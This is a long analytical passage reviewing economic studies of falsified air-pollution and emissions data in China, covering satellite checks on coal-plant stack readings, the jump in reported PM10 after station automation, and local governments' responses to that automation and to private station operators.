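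Over the longer record, the average satellite reading around all 256 plants was 19% lower after July 2014 than before in the key regions, and 16% lower elsewhere. These averages are not adjusted for season, and most of the plants had large neighbours, but they suggest that the air over the key regions became cleaner over the whole period. The regression excludes slow changes of this kind, so it shows only that the satellite readings did not drop when the stack readings did.

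Karplus and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a false deadline of July 2015, when no limit changed. The stack readings rose slightly, which is consistent with the new limit having caused the 2014 fall. They describe the satellite changes as very small, but the satellite half of this test is too imprecise to be of much use. The estimate for isolated plants was −0.129, not far from the −0.183 at the real deadline, and its standard error was almost three times as large.

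They call manipulation in the regions with the toughest limits "plausible", but think it was "far from universal". That caution seems about right, since the study covers only a handful of plants and nobody has ruled out an explanation involving unmonitored boilers.

The method can't identify the plants responsible. Most of the 256 plants had too many neighbours for the comparison, and the result for the rest is a group average. A regulator could use the method to decide where to look first. To find out what an individual plant did, someone has to check its equipment, for example with the manipulation-detecting device that researchers at the Becker Friedman Institute are studying.

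### Why clustering is harder to interpret at a plant

The evidence against the coal plants is a discrepancy between the readings from their monitors and those from satellites. The well-known results on clustering below a limit, such as those of Chen and colleagues and of Ghanem and Zhang, come from measurements of city air.

The same test would be less convincing on stack data, because a power plant can control its emissions far more precisely than a city can control its air. Operators can watch the SO2 reading and run the scrubber, which washes SO2 out of the exhaust, harder as the reading approaches the limit. Since running the scrubber costs money, honest operators have a good reason to stay just below the limit of 50 or 200, and the readings could then show a sharp break there without any falsification.

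A comparison with satellite readings avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the plant's readings fall relative to the limit. It can also reveal a plant that subtracts the same amount from every reading, if the subtraction begins or grows during the period studied. If the plant had always subtracted the same share, both instruments would record the same percentage changes and the comparison would miss the manipulation.

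### What plants did when inspectors came

Plants in the key regions may have been unable to meet the new limit in time. But there is some evidence that coal plants in general could run cleaner than they usually did. Between December 2015 and late 2017, the central government sent inspection teams to every province in five rounds, for about a month each. The teams punished over 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. In *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2019) studied SO2 around 973 coal plants in six provinces before, during and after these visits.

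The study used readings from the city air monitor nearest to each plant, which the plant did not operate, instead of stack data. It compared places under inspection with places that inspectors were not visiting at the time. As a check, it also compared the city readings with stack readings in one province, Henan, and found a close match. This is mildly reassuring about Henan's stack data, though two series that share a seasonal pattern and a long decline would match to some extent anyway.

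SO2 near the plants was 22% to 24% lower (25 to 27 log points) while inspectors were present, and returned to its earlier level after they left. Karplus and Wu say in their introduction that this return took about two months, but in their results they say it took 24 to 36 weeks.

About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, so the cheapest response was to use them properly. To check whether plants had instead generated less electricity, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides around plants that had no equipment to remove them. Nitrogen oxide levels there fell by only 3% to 7%, so Karplus and Wu infer that most of the improvement came from the scrubbers. Traffic also produces nitrogen oxides, however, so the plants may have cut generation by a larger percentage.

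After the inspectors left, state-owned plants that answered to the provincial or national government returned to their old levels faster than others. Karplus and Wu link this to the difficulty city regulators have in disciplining firms that outrank them.

The inspections covered every industry, so some of the fall near a power plant may have come from factories that closed for the month. Other studies also disagree about whether the inspections lowered SO2 and for how long. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that cities kept their lower SO2 levels after the first round of inspections. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant effect on SO2. Both used data for whole cities, where power plants are one of many sources. The finding that levels near coal plants returned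 to what they were before is therefore reasonable but not settled.

Tang and colleagues report that coal plants ran their SO2 equipment for 97% of their operating time between 2014 and 2016, but the other 3% can account for a large share of emissions. If a scrubber removes 95% of the SO2 when it is running and is off for 3% of the time, the hours without it produce 38% of the plant's emissions. A plant could therefore lower its total considerably by keeping the scrubber on, or hide much of that total by losing the data from those hours.

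### National totals from the plants' own readings

Tang and colleagues used stack data on a much larger scale. The environment ministry gave them exclusive access to readings covering about 96% of the country's coal, gas and other thermal generating capacity. They estimate that SO2 emissions from these plants fell by 65% between 2014 and 2017, from 2.21 million tonnes to 0.77 million. Nitrogen oxides fell by 60% and dust by 72%.

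In September 2014, two months after the new limits took effect, the government announced an even stricter "ultra-low" standard of 35 milligrams for SO2. Plants had until 2020 or later to meet it, but by December 2017 plants with 72% of the country's coal capacity were reporting levels below the ultra-low limits for all three pollutants.

Tang and colleagues calculated each plant's emissions in tonnes by multiplying the concentration measured in its stack by the volume of gas that a kilogram of its fuel should produce, and then by the amount of fuel it burned. They used a theoretical gas volume because many plants had not reported their actual flow. If a kilogram of coal produces 10 cubic metres of gas, a plant that burns a million tonnes of coal and reports 35 milligrams of SO2 per cubic metre is calculated to emit 350 tonnes. If the true concentration is 70 milligrams, the plant actually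 emits 700 tonnes. Any understatement in the stack readings therefore carries over in full to the national total.

Tang and colleagues trust the readings mainly because of how they were supervised. Local authorities had to inspect every source at least once a quarter, compare spot checks with the reported values, compare firms with one another to find outliers and manipulation, and publish the results. Tang and colleagues describe the penalties for deleting or forging data as very severe, but historically they were lower than the penalties for exceeding the emissions limit. The quarterly checks also depended on local officials, who often had their own reasons to protect a large plant.

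They also cleaned the data by removing impossible values and zeros recorded during operation, which made up less than 0.2% of readings in every year, and by filling gaps of under five days from nearby values. They treated longer gaps as shutdowns for maintenance, which gave a total downtime of 17.1% for 2015, reasonably close to the official 19.4%. However, a plant that ran for 19 days with its monitor off would be treated as closed. The method would still count the coal it burned, but would apply the average concentration from the hours with readings, which would be too low if the missing hours were dirtier.

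Tang and colleagues give an uncertainty of at most ±2.5% for total emissions. That range covers random variation in the readings, the assumed gas volumes and the estimated fuel use for 2017, but not underreporting by plants. If every plant had understated its concentration by 20%, the true 2017 total would have been 0.96 million tonnes, but the stated range would still have been about ±2.5%. Tang and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they recommend independent audits and checks against measurements from the air.

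Plants had a financial incentive both to cut emissions and to falsify readings. A typical 300-megawatt unit paid about 7 yuan more per megawatt-hour to meet the three ultra-low limits, and an existing unit that met them received a subsidy of 10 yuan per megawatt-hour. If it ran for the equivalent of 4,500 hours a year at full power, it would gain about 4 million yuan a year by complying. This makes a large real reduction believable, because many plants had no need to cheat. But a plant that collected the subsidy on false readings would gain 13.5 million yuan if it wasn't caught.

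Other methods give much higher totals. Tang and colleagues' figures are 18% to 92% lower than earlier estimates, depending on the pollutant and the study. They attribute the difference to the older method's fixed assumptions about emissions per tonne of fuel, which missed recent improvements. *Global near-real-time daily emissions of atmospheric pollutants from power plants* (2026) puts SO2 from Chinese coal plants at 13,300 tonnes a day in 2019, or 4.9 million tonnes a year. That is over six times Tang and colleagues' total for all thermal plants in 2017. For misreporting alone to explain the gap, the average coal plant, which reported 35 milligrams at the end of 2017, would have to have been emitting more than 200. Different assumptions about how well scrubbers work probably explain much of the gap, but China's remaining SO2 emissions will be quite uncertain until someone compares the two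 sets of estimates plant by plant.

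## What happened to reported pollution when city stations sent data directly

When Chinese cities began sending station readings directly to the central government, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre. Greenstone and colleagues measured this at 654 stations in 123 cities, a much larger sample than the few isolated coal plants in the satellite comparison. The size of the jump suggests that many cities had been understating pollution on ordinary days as well as on days close to the blue-sky limit.

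### What changed on the day of the switch

Direct transmission was introduced along with online checks between neighbouring stations and a higher minimum number of hourly readings. Data was also published hourly on government websites and in phone apps, eventually for more than 1,600 stations. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so greater sensitivity can't explain the jump in reported PM10.

Greenstone and colleagues collected daily readings for 2011 to 2016 and took each city's switching date from news reports. They left out the third wave of cities, whose stations were new and had no earlier readings. They then used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in an outcome exactly at a given date. In simplified form, their equation is:

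PM10 = β1 × after + β2 × days + β3 × after × days + weather + station + month + error

"After" is 1 once a station is automated and 0 before, and "days" counts the days from the switch. After removing the usual effects of weather, season and location, the equation in effect fits one straight line to the readings before the switch and another to those after it. The coefficient β1 is the gap between the two lines on the day of the switch. Days close to the switch get the most weight. In the main estimate, a day 131 days away counts about half as much as the day of the switch, and days more than 263 days away don't count.

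| Stations | Jump in PM10 (micrograms) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without adjustments | 34.7 | 14 to 56 |
| All, adjusted for weather, season and station | 34.9 | 24 to 46 |
| First wave | 27.5 | 8 to 47 |
| Second wave | 64.7 | 45 to 84 |
| 84 cities that switched on their deadline | 57.1 | 40 to 74 |

The last row addresses the possibility that cities chose their switch dates strategically. A city with something to hide could have switched early, when the seasonal decline in pollution would mask the jump in reported pollution. Cities that waited for the deadline did not choose their date this way, and their jump was larger than average. Cities that switched early must therefore have had smaller jumps, either because they timed the switch well or because they had less to hide.

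### How far too low the old figures were

In the working paper by Greenstone and colleagues, the increase is 35% of the average after automation, which was 99.5 micrograms. The published abstract gives the increase simply as 35%, which sounds like a rise on the old figures. If the true level was 99.5, the old system would have reported about 64.6, which is 35% too low. Going from 64.6 to 99.5 is a rise of 54%. A 35% rise on the old figures would mean that they had been only 26% too low.

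The working paper doesn't use a consistent base for its percentages. It reports a jump of 33% for the first wave and 76% for the second, which only make sense on a base of about 84 micrograms, roughly the average that cities reported before automation. On that base, the overall jump would be 41%.

Greenstone and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate the true PM10 levels before automation. They trained it on data from after automation to predict PM10 from weather, location, month and satellite readings of aerosol optical depth (AOD), then applied it to the earlier months. Its predictions averaged 24.4 micrograms above the reported levels. The table shows each estimate as the share of true PM10 missing from the old reports.

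| Method | Share missing |
|---|---|
| Jump compared with the average after automation | 35% |
| Jump added to the average reported before automation | 29% |
| Neural network | 22% |
| Comparison with cities that had not yet switched | 21% to 27% |

The 99.5 average is probably too low a base because it includes years up to 2016, when the air was cleaner than in the year of the switch. The estimate that reported pollution was a third too low is therefore at the upper end, and a quarter may be closer.

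The change in reporting also makes the trend in official PM10 data misleading. Reported PM10 averaged 85.1 micrograms per cubic meter in 2012 and 87.7 in 2016, which suggests no progress, while aerosol optical depth (AOD) fell by 18%.

### Whether the air itself became dirtier

Both deadlines fell on 1 January, when pollution in China is near its winter peak. Judging by the shares of cities that switched early, about 30 of the 84 deadline cities switched on 1 January 2013 and about 54 on 1 January 2014. All stations in a city switched together, so the 654 stations are not 654 independent experiments, and one large smog in early January could have affected dozens of cities at once. Beijing had an exceptionally severe smog in mid-January 2013.

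AOD did not jump at the switch. The estimated change was −0.005 on an average of about 0.56, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 6%. This is good evidence against a large and lasting rise in actual pollution, but weaker evidence against a short one, because the AOD data are monthly and follow PM10 only loosely at any single station (partial correlation 0.12). Greenstone and colleagues also found no significant jump in readings from US diplomatic posts, or in temperature, rain, humidity or wind.

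A smog in January 2013 also can't explain why the second wave had an even larger jump a year later.

The most useful check is a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures the difference between two groups' changes over the same period. Greenstone and colleagues compared 242 stations that made the switch on 1 January 2013 with 123 that did so a year later. Smog that affected both groups equally would cancel out. They also paired each station in the first group with the nearest one in the second, since neighbouring stations are likely to have the same weather and smog.

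With this pairing, the automated stations reported 27% more PM10 in the first two months after the switch, 38% more in months three and four, 34% more in months five and six, and 27% more in months seven to twelve. Each figure is relative to the last two months before the switch. The working paper gives the increases as 24% to 32% because it treats log points as percentages.

The last estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that the increase lasted a full year is slightly weaker than the evidence that it happened. Without the pairing, readings at first-wave stations were already rising relative to the others before the switch, by 12 to 19 micrograms. The pairing removes most, but not all, of this earlier trend.

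### How officials had lowered the readings

Moving days from just above the blue-sky limit to just below it can't account for a jump of this size. In the worst city that Ghanem and colleagues found, officials altered nearly 40 days a year, and they assumed that no alteration exceeded 45 micrograms. Alterations on that scale would lower the city's annual average by at most 5 micrograms. Most of the missing 35 micrograms must have come from larger or more frequent understatements, which leave no visible break at the limit.

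The change in the variability of the readings suggests that staff had been taking more off high readings than off low ones. After automation, the standard deviation of daily PM10 within a month rose by 42%. If staff had subtracted the same amount from every reading, the average would have risen when they stopped but the standard deviation would have stayed the same. If they had cut every reading by the same percentage, both would have risen by the same proportion, and the average did rise by 41% from its level before automation. The close match could be a coincidence, and cutting only the readings from the worst days would also have reduced the variability.

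Before automation, the data from some stations looked almost artificial. One station in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, reported about 11 micrograms with little change from day to day, then several times as much after automation. Readings at a station in Shijiazhuang, near Beijing, rose from around 100 to between 200 and 800. Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these examples, and they also show two stations, in Beijing and Beihai, where reported levels changed little.

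It is harder to tell how much of the understatement came from false figures and how much from leaving out bad days. Greenstone and colleagues repeated the analysis for stations with few missing days in the year before automation. At stations missing no more than 10% of days, reported pollution jumped by 55.5 micrograms, although the estimate is imprecise. With looser cut-offs, the jump was between 27 and 37 micrograms. Leaving out bad days therefore can't have been the main cause of the understatement.

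Staff could still have left out bad hours, because a daily average needed only 12 hours of data. But dropping the dirtiest 12 hours of a day would make the reported average a third too low only if those hours were on average twice as polluted as the rest. That may happen on some days but is unlikely on nearly all of them, so at least some of the figures were probably false.

The results for other pollutants are inconclusive. Officials had little reason to understate nitrogen dioxide or SO2, which seldom determined a city's index. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 parts per billion when stations began sending data directly. The working paper describes this as a 6% rise, but it is about 15% of the paper's own averages, which are around 20 parts per billion. Dropping smoggy hours would lower the reported levels of several pollutants at once, so the rise could reflect earlier selective reporting.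 SO2 showed no significant jump, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 5.6 on an average of about 15, so SO2 could have been understated as badly as PM10 without producing a significant result.

The clustering below the limit disappeared. Greenstone and colleagues tested the automated readings at seven cut-offs, including the old blue-sky limit of 150 micrograms, and found no break at any of them. However, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, note that the government dropped the blue-sky target in 2013 and began judging cities by the fall in their average particle levels. Officials then had much less reason to care whether a day's score was 100 or 101, so the break might have disappeared even without automation.

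### Which cities had the largest jumps

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate a separate jump for 74 cities. More than 70% of the estimates were positive, and 33 of those were statistically significant; chance alone would produce about two. In 12 cities the jump exceeded 75 micrograms.

The average jump in reported pollution across these cities was 28.9 micrograms in the working paper and 28.2 in the published version, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The working paper's average falls to 17.1 when more precise estimates are given more weight. This means the largest jumps tend to come from the cities with the noisiest data, and a typical city may have understated its pollution by less than the unweighted average.

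Richer cities had smaller jumps. The jump was about 12 micrograms smaller for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of income per head. Greenstone and colleagues think residents of richer cities may demand more transparency and their governments may be more willing to provide it.

More polluted cities had larger jumps. The jump was about 21 micrograms larger for each standard deviation increase in the neural network's estimate of true PM10. Greenstone and colleagues take this as a sign that leaders feared being punished for high pollution. But part of the link is arithmetic, because leaving out the same share of pollution produces a larger jump in a more polluted city. If every city left out 30%, a city with a true level of 60 micrograms would jump by 18, and one with a true level of 150 would jump by 45.

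The share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption did little to predict the size of its jump in reported pollution. Jumps were about 17 micrograms smaller in cities whose party secretary had a degree in science or engineering. But Greenstone and colleagues tested several personal characteristics, and this one made no difference in their larger sample of 118 cities.

### Searches for masks and air filters

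Greenstone and colleagues used data from Baidu, China's largest search engine, to test whether people reacted to the new figures. Its index of searches for anti-haze masks rose by about 11 points at the switch, from an average of 0.6. Searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Both were still higher 7 to 12 months later. Baidu searches rose and fell with sales on the shopping site Taobao during the period for which sales data exist, so people probably bought more of both products.

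Air-filter searches rose by 26% in cities where Greenstone and colleagues had found misreporting and by about 13% elsewhere. Since people searched more even where the readings hadn't jumped, part of the effect must come from the publicity that accompanied the new system. Greenstone and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the higher readings.

An earlier estimate implies that breathing an extra 35 micrograms of PM10 per cubic meter permanently would shorten the average person's life by 2.24 years. Residents had been exposed to that pollution all along, but the official figures had given them less reason to protect themselves.

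### Which part of the reform made the difference

In 49 of the 123 cities, stations reported no PM10 for more than two months before the switch. Some cities had suspended reporting while they installed and tested instruments for the new pollutants, which is an ordinary reason for a gap. But the gap means the "before" line in those 49 cities has to be extended across months with no data. The overall results were similar without these cities, and the city-by-city estimates above exclude them.

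A bigger limitation is that the government also introduced a new air quality index, set new targets and began monitoring new pollutants at the same time, while the public was paying much more attention to smog. National changes can't explain the whole pattern, because readings in the second wave of cities jumped a year after those in the first. The rest must be due to something that arrived in each city together with automation.

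The remaining possible explanations are direct transmission, online checks, the higher minimum number of hours and hourly publication. The higher minimum is probably not enough by itself, because the jump was also large at stations that already had few missing days. These data can't separate the effects of the other three. Officials may have stopped altering figures because the readings no longer passed through them, because software would flag odd values, or because residents could compare the figures with what they saw outside. The data also end in 2016, just as private firms began to take over the stations, so they don't show whether local governments later found ways to influence those operators.

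### Comparisons with readings from American diplomatic posts

The US embassy in Beijing began monitoring the air first, followed by the consulates in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2011, Chengdu in 2012 and Shenyang in 2013, according to *Directional dependence between major cities in China based on copula regression*. Their staff had no stake in how Chinese officials were assessed. The Chinese government disliked the monitoring, and Zhou reports in *The diplomacy of air pollution* that a vice minister told journalists it broke diplomatic conventions and Chinese law.

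The American readings are an imperfect standard. Each comes from a single point in a city, and *Understanding the Rising Phase of the PM2.5 Concentration Evolution* mentions that the diplomatic posts did not verify their data. The readings also covered only PM2.5, which China's national network did not report until the reform, so researchers can't use them to compare the same pollutant before and after automation and have to work around this.

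Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, compared Beijing's official index with the embassy's. Up to the end of 2012, the official figures had a gap just above 100 and a surplus just below it. The embassy's index had no such gap, which suggests that the city had not cleaned its air on borderline days. The comparison is rough because a day with a PM10 index just under 100 could have a quite different PM2.5 index, so even a real gap would have been blurred in the embassy data.

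Stoerk then used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many large sets of numbers. The predicted share for a digit d is log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. An official who changes 104 to 98 replaces a first digit of 1 with a 9, which changes these shares. Stoerk measured the distance from the law with a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between actual and predicted shares, each divided by the predicted share. Beijing's figures fitted the law badly until the end of 2012 and closely from then on, while the fit of the embassy's figures didn't change. He concluded that misreporting had probably ended.

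That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Stoerk's official data end on 18 March 2013, so the period of honest reporting covers only 78 days, all in one winter. Beijing also began to include PM2.5 in its index on 31 December 2012, which could have changed the first digits even if reporting became no more honest. If unmanipulated index values had been spread evenly between 50 and 149, half would begin with 1 and none with 2, 3 or 4, which is far from the distribution Benford's law predicts. A new index with more values above 200 would fit better. The embassy used its own index throughout, so the steady fit of its data doesn't rule this out. Stoerk also warns that neither of his tests would detect a shift in the whole distribution.

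Later comparisons could use both American and official PM2.5 readings. In *PM2.5 Data Reliability, Consistency and Air Quality Assessment in Five Chinese Cities*, Liang, Li and colleagues found the two consistent. According to Turiel and Kaufmann, this work showed that official readings from 2013 to 2015 were not lower than the American ones.

Turiel and Kaufmann reached a less reassuring result for January 2015 to June 2017. They averaged the official stations in each of the five cities, giving more weight to those near the American monitor, and estimated the usual relation between the two series. Across all five cities it was:

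American reading = 4.42 + 1.016 × official reading

An official reading of 100 normally corresponded to an American reading of 106. This small difference is not a sign of misreporting, because most of the American monitors were in city centres. Turiel and Kaufmann looked instead for single hours when the readings departed sharply from their usual relation. They used impulse indicator saturation, which tries a separate adjustment for every hour and keeps those significant at the 1% level.

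The procedure would have flagged about 1,012 of the 101,245 hours by chance. It flagged 1,390, and in 68% of those the official reading was too low relative to the American one. Beijing, Shenyang, Guangzhou and Chengdu all had more flagged hours than expected, while Shanghai had slightly fewer, with 189 against an expected 196. Flagged hours with low official readings were also more common when the American monitors recorded heavy pollution. Turiel and Kaufmann conclude that officials were still misreporting, but by hiding the worst hours instead of moving days across a limit. This would make sense once the target was a lower annual average.

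The link with heavy pollution is weaker evidence than it seems, because Turiel and Kaufmann used the American reading both to judge how polluted an hour was and to decide whether the official figure was too low. If the American instrument reads too high for an hour, that hour will appear both heavily polluted and underreported, even if the official figure is right. Smoke or fireworks near a consulate would have a similar effect, because they would raise the reading from one American monitor much more than the average of eight to twelve official stations. However, the Shanghai result shows that the method doesn't always produce a surplus. Five pairs of stations in Taiwan, where Turiel and Kaufmann had no reason to suspect misreporting, had no surplus either, although each pair compared two single stations rather than one station with an average.

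Even if every unusual hour was due to falsification, the effect on average pollution was tiny. The 1,390 adjustments average 12.9 micrograms after positive and negative ones are netted. Spread over all hours, that is less than 0.2 micrograms, compared with the 35-microgram rise in reported PM10 at automation. The method would miss a steady understatement, because it would become part of the usual relation between the two series. But a large one is unlikely in these five cities, because the two sets of readings were normally close.

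Turiel and Kaufmann also tried the method on Xinyu and Xinyang, two smaller cities where the environment ministry had caught officials tampering with one station in each city in September and October 2017. Comparing the affected station with others in the same city, they found 106 anomalous hours in Xinyu and 93 in Xinyang during those two months, when about 71 and 57 would be expected by chance. The number of anomalous hours was also significantly higher than expected in four of the ten earlier two-month periods in Xinyu and three of the ten in Xinyang, but in none of the seven later periods. The tampering had probably begun well before anyone was caught, at stations that were already sending their readings directly to the central government.

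## How local governments responded to automatic stations

Automatic transmission stopped local staff from editing the figures, but city leaders still needed good ones. Economists have found evidence that cities cleaned the air, at least around the stations, and also influenced the readings in new ways.

### More enforcement near the stations

Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied the third wave of automation, whose stations began transmitting on 1 January 2015. The 177 cities in this wave had never had systematic air monitoring. The environment ministry based the number of stations in each city on its population and built-up area, and chose the sites with a simulation that accounted for buildings, traffic and seasonal winds. City leaders therefore had little say in how closely the ministry watched them. If they had chosen the number of stations, cities with many might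 have differed from the rest in ways that also affect pollution, which could have biased the study's comparison.

Axbard and Deng collected 55,000 penalty records from these cities' environmental bureaus for 2010 to 2017, about 22,000 of them for air pollution. The bureaus suspended production in roughly half of the air pollution cases and imposed a fine in roughly half. Axbard and Deng matched the records to 36,106 industrial firms within 50 kilometres of a station, then compared firms close to a station with those farther away in the same city, before and after 2015.

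Firms within 10 kilometres of a station became about 60% more likely to receive a penalty for air pollution. The estimate in the published version is 72%, or 0.33 percentage points on an average of 0.46%, according to *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"* (La Nauze and Tan, 2024). La Nauze and Tan reran the published analysis, found only minor coding anomalies and obtained the same main result.

The bureaus also concentrated on heavily polluting firms and punished them more severely. With stations in place, they punished more firms in dry periods, which are usually dirtier because rain washes particles out of the air. Without stations, rainfall did not affect how many firms they punished. Penalties for water and solid-waste pollution did not rise near the stations, so the bureaus had not simply become stricter with every firm in the area.

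To find out whether the whole city benefited, Axbard and Deng used satellite readings of AOD, averaged over each city's entire territory. Moving pollution from one district to another would not count as an improvement on this measure. They estimated the effect of an extra station in three ways:

- They compared changes over time in cities with more and fewer stations.
- They repeated this using the number of stations that the ministry's rule prescribed, in case some cities had installed a different number.
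- They compared cities just above and just below the thresholds at which the rule prescribed another station.

All three produced similar results. One more station increased enforcement by about 20% and lowered aerosol optical depth by about 3%. The median city had three stations.

The effects seem to have depended on mayors' career incentives, because Axbard and Deng found them only where the mayor was young enough to expect promotion. Public pressure probably mattered less, since extra stations barely increased online searches about pollution.

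### Clean-up that stayed near the stations

In a less encouraging study of the same programme, *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024), Yang, Lin and colleagues found that pollution next to automatic stations fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. They concluded that local governments had directed their efforts at the places where the central government measured pollution.

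The study covers all three waves of cities and uses satellite-derived PM2.5 for grid cells across China from 2008 to 2017. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, a summary by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), defines "next to" a station as within 3 kilometres. Pollution in monitored and unmonitored areas had followed similar trends before automation. The effect weakened steadily with distance and approached zero beyond 120 kilometres. For cities as a whole, the estimated effect was a small, statistically insignificant reduction.

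Local governments were fairly open about targeting pollution near the stations. Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that mention special measures there, such as dust control and restrictions on coal and traffic. Satellites also detected fewer of the hot spots that industrial plants produce. The probability of observing industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a station fell by 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas.

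Humidity near the stations also rose, which suggests that cities were spraying water there. The humidity data cannot distinguish spraying a dusty district, which gives residents cleaner air, from spraying a station's inlet, which improves only the reading. Wetting one inlet would hardly change a satellite estimate, though, so the 3.2% fall was probably real. If the satellite product was calibrated against the same ground stations, however, false readings could have distorted its estimates too.

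The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system, presumably because they could no longer use their usual method after automation. It was also larger in cities whose leaders had better promotion prospects and in cities with a pollution-reduction target.

People who live near a station benefit from this kind of clean-up, but the official figure becomes less representative of the city as a whole. The government judges a city by the average of its stations. If pollution falls by 10% around every station and stays the same elsewhere, the city reports a 10% improvement even though most of its territory saw none. Stations also tend to be in richer and more urban districts, so residents of those districts gain most.

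### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Axbard and Deng | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 177 with their first stations | All three waves |
| Effect near stations | About 60% more enforcement within 10 km | 3.2% less PM2.5 within 3 km |
| City-wide comparison | More stations against fewer | Automation, as it reached cities in turn |
| City-wide effect | 3% lower AOD per extra station | Small, not significant |

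Both studies found that local governments did more near the stations. They disagree about whether the city as a whole became cleaner.

The choice of cities could explain part of the disagreement. In the first two waves, 113 of 161 cities already had manual stations, so automation gave the central government better information about places it already monitored. The third wave gave it information it had never had. The effect of automation may well have been larger in the third-wave cities, and an average across all three waves would not show the difference.

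The two city-wide estimates also measure different effects. Axbard and Deng estimated the effect of an additional station, while Yang and colleagues estimated the average effect of automation. A statistically insignificant average effect doesn't prove that automation made no difference.

Clean-up within 3 kilometres of a station can't produce the city-wide fall that Axbard and Deng report. A circle with that radius covers 28 square kilometres, so in a prefecture of 10,000 square kilometres, a 3.2% fall inside it would lower the prefecture's average by less than 0.01%. If an extra station lowered AOD by 3% across the whole prefecture, the bureaus must have acted against polluters over a much wider area, or against large plants whose smoke travels far.

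That is possible, because 40% of the firms in Axbard and Deng's sample were within 10 kilometres of a station. If a bureau made a large plant clean up, pollution might fall both near the station and 20 kilometres away. Yang and colleagues' local comparison would then miss most of the improvement, because it measures only the difference in pollution between areas near a station and areas farther away. Both sets of results can therefore be roughly right, but the 3% estimate holds only if enforcement had quite far-reaching effects.

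### The stations change hands

City environmental bureaus still operated and maintained the stations until 2016, and reports of staff spraying water near the sensors reached the ministry.

The ministry responded by hiring private operators. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how the ministry tried to keep them independent. In October 2015 it invited bids for nearly all the national stations, divided into 12 lots, and in December it announced six winners with two lots each. Each lot contained cities in several distant provinces, which made it harder for an operator to build close ties with local officials. Most provinces had two operators, probably so that the ministry could compare neighbouring cities. No operator ran stations in its home city, and the ministry paid all the running costs.

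The private operators took over the stations during 2016, nearly all of them by October. Axbard and Deng found that station readings then followed satellite values more closely, as one would expect if manipulation had declined. Each extra station also had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution under a private operator than under the city. They treat these results cautiously because the stations all changed hands within months of each other, so other events of that period, such as the central government's inspection campaign, could have contributed.

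The ministry barred operators from taking money from a city for running its national stations, but a gap in the rules let them sell the city other goods or services.

### Cities give their operators other work

City and county environmental bureaus also buy their own monitoring equipment and services, mostly for stations in industrial zones and less urban areas. Fisman and colleagues found 431 such contracts with the six operators from 2015 to 2018. They tested whether a city became more likely to buy from the company that ran its national stations than from the other five.

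In simplified form, their equation is:

contract = β × own operator × after 2015 + pair + city-year + company-year + trends + error

"Contract" is 1 if a city and a company signed at least one contract in a given quarter and 0 otherwise. The pair term removes any lasting preference a city had for a particular company. The city-year term accounts for years when a city buys more from all companies, and the company-year term accounts for years when a company sells more in all cities. β is the extra increase for the city's own operator after these adjustments.

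In the unadjusted figures, a city's future operator was 4.9 percentage points less likely than the other companies to receive a contract in any given quarter before the reform, and 5.5 points more likely after it. The difference is 10.4 points, or 16.6 with all the adjustments. The average probability in 2015 was 12.5%, so the chance of a contract more than doubled. The increase came abruptly at the start of 2016, with no sign of it in the preceding quarters.

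These percentages make the contracts look more common than they were. The main sample contains only the 128 pairs of cities and companies that signed at least one contract during the four years. Across all 1,926 possible pairs, the increase was 1.2 percentage points on a base of 0.9%. The proportional increase is the same, about 133%, but most cities never gave their operator any other work. In the data Fisman and colleagues use to compare cities, 34 of 291 did.

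This first step of the argument is the most secure, because the ministry assigned the companies to cities. Neither distance, nor a contract in 2015, nor a headquarters in the same province predicted the match. It is therefore hard to explain why cities would suddenly have preferred their assigned company unless the assignment was the reason.

The reason could be innocent, since a company that already has technicians in the city may be easier to find and trust. Fisman and colleagues reply that familiarity should have grown gradually, whereas the contracts increased immediately. Familiarity should also have mattered more for companies based far away, but it did not. The researchers also considered that a city might want equipment compatible with the national stations, but the one equipment list they could obtain contained nothing made by any of the six companies.

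### Leaders who could still be promoted

If cities were buying influence, leaders who could still be promoted should have been the most eager to do so. City leaders normally retire at 60 and must have three years left to serve when they are promoted. Promotions cluster around the National People's Congress, which met in March 2018, so a party secretary who was 58 by then had little chance of promotion.

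Fisman and colleagues found an increase of 3.5 points in cities whose secretary was 58 or older, too small to distinguish from zero. The increase was 21.8 points larger in cities with younger secretaries. The effect was strongest among secretaries approaching the cut-off and dropped sharply between ages 57 and 58.

Those figures exclude Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, where party secretaries retire at 65. When the four cities are included, the increase under older secretaries is 11.0 points and statistically significant, while the additional effect of a younger secretary falls to 13.8. The different retirement age is a good reason to exclude these cities, but they account for only 64 of 2,044 observations, equivalent to four pairs. The groups are so small that these few pairs change the result considerably. The age pattern supports the idea that promotion mattered, but it doesn't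 show that older leaders never made such deals.

### Reported pollution falls after a contract

Fisman and colleagues then examined how readings changed after a city first signed a contract with its own operator, using daily data from about 1,470 stations for 2016 to 2018. They adjusted for weather, each station's usual level, conditions common to a province or an operator in each quarter, and each city's own trend. They ran the same calculation on satellite-based PM2.5 around each station. The table converts their estimates from log points to percentages.

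| Measure | Change after the contract | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PM2.5 | −5.4% | −9% to −2% |
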